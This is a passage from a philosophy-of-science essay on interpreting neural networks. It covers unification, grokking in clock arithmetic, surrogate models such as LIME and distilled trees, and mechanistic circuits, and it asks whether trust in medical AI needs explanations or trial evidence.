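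In the second part of their reply, Erasmus and Brunet turn from single explanations to theories. They argue that unificationism assesses whole theories, and that AI research has a good deal of unity. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights in training, helps researchers analyse many different systems. The classifier's design can sort pictures into more than 1,000 categories. Interpretation techniques, such as approximating a network with a decision tree, also carry over from one network to another.

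This partly changes the subject. Prasetya asked whether a network's output has a unifying explanation, and methods that many researchers share don't supply one. Biologists use the same microscopes to study very different organisms, but this doesn't unify their explanations of those organisms. As Erasmus and Brunet say, Kitcher judges derivations by the set they belong to, but he does so to decide which individual derivations explain. Their point about shared designs is more relevant, because a shared design can provide a pattern from which to derive the outputs of many networks. They don't develop it that far, and claim only "a modicum of unification" for interpretation methods.

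### When networks find a unified solution

The philosopher David Freeborn thinks both sides were wrong to look for one answer that would cover all networks. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026), he argues that networks usually organise what they have learned like a student who passes an arithmetic test by memorising hundreds of separate sums. In his view, they find a unified solution, like a student who learns one rule that works for all the sums, only under certain conditions. He calls this the conditionality thesis.

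He gives three reasons why patchwork is the default. Large networks have enough capacity to fit data piece by piece, and can even memorise images with random labels. Training makes small adjustments, which tend to reach local solutions first, such as recognising an object by its background. Once a patchwork gives the right answers on the training data, the basic training objective does little or nothing to replace it with anything simpler.

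His main example of a network that did unify comes from experiments on clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 5 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers trained a small network on some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing. It soon got the training sums right but did no better than chance on the test sums. After much more training, its score on the test sums suddenly rose to nearly perfect.

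Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the network's calculations in 2023 and found that it had learned to add by combining rotations. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is a turn of 300 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3. The same procedure works for every pair of numbers.

Freeborn identifies two conditions behind the change. The training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and the task had a simple rule for the network to find. He suggests more tentatively that giving the network each number as a separate symbol may also have helped. For contrast, he cites a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Arithmetic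 was only a small part of what these models were trained on as they learned to predict text.

The evidence is good for clock arithmetic but thinner for networks in general, as Freeborn partly acknowledges. He chose the case because researchers can see clearly what the network is doing, which is usually not possible in larger systems. He offers the thesis as a framework for the dispute, not a resolution. In his view, Prasetya is right about typical networks, and Erasmus and Brunet are right that interpretation can reveal unifying structure.

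How a network organises its knowledge is distinct from whether people can give a unified explanation of its outputs, but it can affect whether they can. Anyone who knows the rotation procedure can derive the clock network's answers from a few principles, without going through the weights one by one. Neither side of the 2022 exchange identified anything comparable in the breast-density classifier. There may also have been no simple rule for the classifier to learn, since it learned from the ratings of radiologists who sometimes disagree.

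## What interpretation is, its kinds, and what it does for trust

Erasmus and colleagues propose defining interpretation as a process that takes one explanation and produces another that is easier to understand. The step from the clock-arithmetic network's weights to its rotations is an interpretation by this definition.

Erasmus and his co-authors call the explanation someone starts with the interpretandum and the new one the interpretans. Each is a complete explanation, with its own explanandum, explanans and a process, such as deduction, that connects them. The process of interpretation shows how the new explanation relates to the old one, for example that it gives nearly the same outputs. Interpreting a network therefore means interpreting an explanation that involves the network.

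The authors waver on whether an interpretation has to succeed, sometimes defining it by its aim and sometimes by its result. If a developer gives a radiologist a heat map that she can't make sense of, the developer has interpreted something under the first definition but not the second. Even under the second, the same heat map might still be an interpretation for an engineer. The authors add that assessing success requires first deciding what makes explanations understandable, a question they leave to other research.

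### Partial or total, local or global

In a partial interpretation, the explanandum stays the same. Someone who finds the weight-by-weight explanation of a label too long might look for a shorter explanation of that label. A partial interpretation can also keep the premises and change only the route from them to the conclusion. Erasmus and colleagues mention the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. A computer carries out many steps of the known proof, and a proof short enough to hold in mind would be a partial interpretation of it.

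In a total interpretation, all three parts change. Suppose the conclusion of an explanation derived from the breast-density classifier is that a variable *v* is relevant to the classification, but the reader doesn't know what *v* stands for. An investigator finds that it stands for radiologically white tissue and replaces *v* with those words throughout. The conclusion of the new explanation is that white tissue is relevant.

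With total interpretation, it is not obvious why understanding one thing should help anyone understand another. The answer is easy for *v*, because the two explanations describe the same tissue under different names. But the authors also consider replacing whiteness with a different property, tissue density, and they say that this substitution needs a justification. Even then, they consider similarity only a good place to start looking for understanding.

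Whether an interpretation is local or global depends on the range of outputs it explains. An explanation E′ is local relative to another explanation E if and only if the outputs E′ covers are a subset of those E covers. The authors imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. The function h(x) = |x| explains all its outputs. For someone who cares only about positive inputs, the simpler function f(x) = x explains the outputs equally well.

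Their other example is Newton's law of gravitation, which explains the force between any two of the eight planets, 28 pairs in all. A version of the law restricted to the Earth explains the force in only the seven pairs that include the Earth, so it is local relative to the full law.

### Approximation

An interpretation can also replace a complicated function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs. If f is the network and g is its replacement, one measure of how far they differ over a range of inputs X is the integrated squared deviation:

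∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx, taken over X.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how much an approximation's error depends on the range it covers. Let f(x) = x² and let g(x) = 2x − 1, the straight line that touches the curve at x = 1. The difference between them is (x − 1)², so the squared deviation is (x − 1)⁴. This adds up to 0.000004 between 0.9 and 1.1, but to 6.6 between 0 and 3, and the greater length of the range accounts for very little of the increase. The line can also get the direction of change wrong, since at x = −1 a small increase in x makes x² smaller but 2x − 1 larger.

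LIME, a widely used method, applies the same idea to networks. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the network's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. For a mammogram, the result might show which patches of the image contributed most to the label "dense". SHAP, a related method, divides a prediction among the features of the input. Erasmus and colleagues classify both as local and approximative. The methods are also partial relative to an explanation of everything the network does, because they explain less, but not relative to the weight-by-weight explanation of one label, because they explain the same label by other means.

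Linear models are too rigid to imitate a whole network, so global interpretations often use decision trees. In tree distillation, a program generates many inputs, records the network's output for each, and trains a tree on the pairs. It can generate as many pairs as it needs, but trees that closely imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Limiting a tree's depth makes it easier to read but less accurate. Erasmus and his coauthors acknowledge this trade-off between accuracy and understandability, which now applies to the interpretation instead of the network.

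### Is a close enough copy an isomorphism?

Two things are isomorphic if their parts match one to one in a way that preserves their structure. An isomorphic explanation loses nothing, but a particular person may still find it easier to understand, just as they may find a sentence easier in one language than in an equivalent translation. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a tree which approximates a network to an arbitrary degree has "in a way" gone beyond approximation and become an interpretation by isomorphism.

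This is doubtful for two reasons. The mathematical result they rely on guarantees that for any margin of error above zero, there is a tree that stays within it, but not that any single tree has no error. An ordinary tree gives a single fixed value at the end of each branch, so it can only approximate the line f(x) = x between 0 and 1 with a staircase. With ten equal steps the largest error is 0.05, and with a thousand it is 0.0005, but no finite number of steps brings it to zero.

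More seriously, even identical outputs don't imply the same structure. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both give 5,050, but a description of how the second works would be false of the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match what the network computes at each layer. Squared deviation between outputs measures only behavioural faithfulness, so a distilled tree could score perfectly and reveal nothing about how the network works.

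### Are surrogate models explanations at all?

Páez thinks that surrogate models, such as distilled trees, are always false of the original model and so fail the factivity requirement that Erasmus and his coauthors accept. He cites Rudin's argument that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, which nobody would then need.

"Always" is too strong. The function f(x) = x is simpler than the absolute-value network but matches it exactly for positive inputs. Many real networks are similar. If every node uses the common function that returns zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged, the network consists of linear pieces, so a linear model can match its raw output scores exactly within some region around almost any image. But that region may be tiny, and LIME usually fits its model over a wider one.

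The objection holds for most surrogates, and it undermines the definition of interpretation. An interpretans has to be an explanation, and explanations have to be true, but most approximations are false. Erasmus and colleagues do not address this. They could replace the claim that the network computes g with the claim that its scores lie within a stated distance of g. Suppose a surrogate gives a mammogram 0.71 for heterogeneous and no more than 0.16 for any other category, and each score is within 0.05 of the network's. The network's own score for heterogeneous must then be at least 0.66 and its others at most 0.21, so the label follows from true premises. This repair requires a guaranteed limit on the error for that image, which a low average error doesn't provide. It also provides only a deduction of the label and doesn't identify what caused it.

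If Páez is also right that the four models of explanation cannot explain a whole network, a global interpretation has no interpretandum. In the absolute-value example, however, the global explanandum is just a set of individual outputs, which a collection of deductions can cover. Those deductions still do not explain why the network treats a whole class of inputs alike.

Páez suggests pursuing what he calls "understandable AI" instead. In his view, people show that they understand a system by using it successfully, such as by predicting what it will do, working out what would have changed its output, or repairing it. An advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether someone understands. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin to say that a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its purpose. But one of his main examples, short lists of if-then rules for predicting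 strokes, does not fit, because the lists' designers trained them on patient data, not on another model's outputs. The lists performed about as well as some more complex methods, so they support Rudin's case for replacing complex models better than they support surrogates.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, object to the definition itself. They call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative" and say it departs from ordinary usage. Computer scientists who want to make a model interpretable usually want to understand the model, not to improve an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding.

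LIME lends this objection some support. It needs only a network's outputs, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial system whose weights are secret. The hospital would then produce an interpretans without having an interpretandum. Erasmus and his coauthors could reply that the relation between the two explanations holds whether or not the hospital has both, but this fits badly with their description of interpretation as something a person does to an explanation.

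### Circuits inside networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, start from the weights. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues investigated how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The team generated images that activated each neuron in the first five convolution layers as strongly as possible, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections between groups. Neurons sensitive to simple edge-like patterns fed into others that detected lines, and these fed into curve detectors. This group of connected neurons, called a circuit, involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

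The team also tested the description by changing the colour and fill of the curves. The curve detectors kept responding, which suggested that they were not just recognising certain curved objects. One researcher then followed the description to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and that network's responses closely resembled those of the original.

Whether the circuit is a partial interpretation of the explanation in terms of weights or the first real explanation depends on the explanandum. If the explanandum is one neuron's response to one picture, the weights and pixels already entail that response, and the circuit explains it in terms that people can follow, which fits the definition of partial interpretation very well. If it is the network's general ability to detect curves, the circuit has a better claim to be the first explanation, because the weights entail each response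 separately but nothing in a list of weights refers to curves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the features inside networks to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose and then look for. Finding the circuit took experiments of this kind, as well as a clearer way of writing down what was already known.

A single neuron is often a poor unit for such accounts, because it may respond to several unrelated things. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, discusses work at the AI company Anthropic that broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences and others to legal language. A human evaluator, who did not know which was which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers could choose how many features to look for, and looking for more gave a finer picture.

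This fits the view that interpretation depends on the user, since an engineer may want a more detailed picture than a doctor does. Rabiza calls functional accounts of networks "mechanism sketches" because they leave out the physical details of the computer. He also warns that these accounts may still be hard to understand, since some features inside networks are too subtle or abstract to match any familiar concept.

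### Does the trust puzzle go away?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that if trust requires only explainability, the puzzle about accuracy and trust is no cause for worry, because a complex network is as explainable as a simple one.

The condition is hard to accept. The fact that someone could print out the breast-density classifier's weights does not help a patient judge it. People who ask for explanations to assess a system generally want ones they can understand, so the same puzzle arises about "understandable" as about "explainable".

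Interpretation can make an explanation understandable without simplifying the network, so a hospital can keep a complex, accurate network and give each user an explanation that suits them. Erasmus and colleagues warn that demands for explanations everyone can understand may turn into demands for simple and possibly weaker systems.

This works only if the interpretation is faithful to the parts of the model that matter. In the pneumonia case, doctors needed to discover that the model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of patients have asthma, and that a surrogate ignores asthma but otherwise copies the model perfectly. It would agree with the model on at least 98% of patients but omit the one rule that made the model dangerous. A doctor who understood the surrogate would trust the model more despite having less reason to trust it.

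Kästner and Crook note that lay people often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. If so, a patient may not need her own interpretation, as long as an engineer or a regulator has a good one.

The experiments that Páez reviews give limited support to the idea that current methods provide understanding. In 2020, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people maps of the pixels that influenced a network's classifications. The maps gave "very limited help" in predicting how the network would classify new images. In a 2021 experiment, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues asked people to identify the factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Rules helped with the first task but not the second, and examples of what would have changed the advice helped with neither. These studies did not test clinicians, who might make better use of an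 explanation in their own field. A survey of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of what would have changed the outcome found that only 36 included a study with users.

### Trust based on results

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the appropriate kinds of trust in AI do not require explanations. He grants that some kinds of trust plausibly do, but argues that they are the wrong kinds to have in AI. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system as an object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron, summarising his view as allowing trust in unexplainable systems given "a sound inductive basis".

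A large trial can supply such a basis. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, which reports the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

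The trial is much better evidence than the breast-density classifier's 94% acceptance rate, because it compared two randomly assigned groups and counted cancers, not how often a radiologist agreed. A woman offered AI-supported screening in a similar programme has good reason to trust it, even if nobody can tell her what the network's weights do. To that extent Baron is right, and the puzzle's premise that assessment requires an explanation is false.

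But the trial tested radiologists working with one system in one country's screening programme. It gives less assurance about other scanners, populations or altered software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that when the stakes are high, people should want not only a good record but also reasons that concern the content of a prediction, partly because no set of tests can cover every possible input.

Kästner and Crook describe how the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this, and a heat map highlighting the label would not have explained why the model relied on it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. A hospital could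 reasonably adopt a screening system based on a trial and still want someone to examine its internal workings before using it on patients or machines that the trial did not include.
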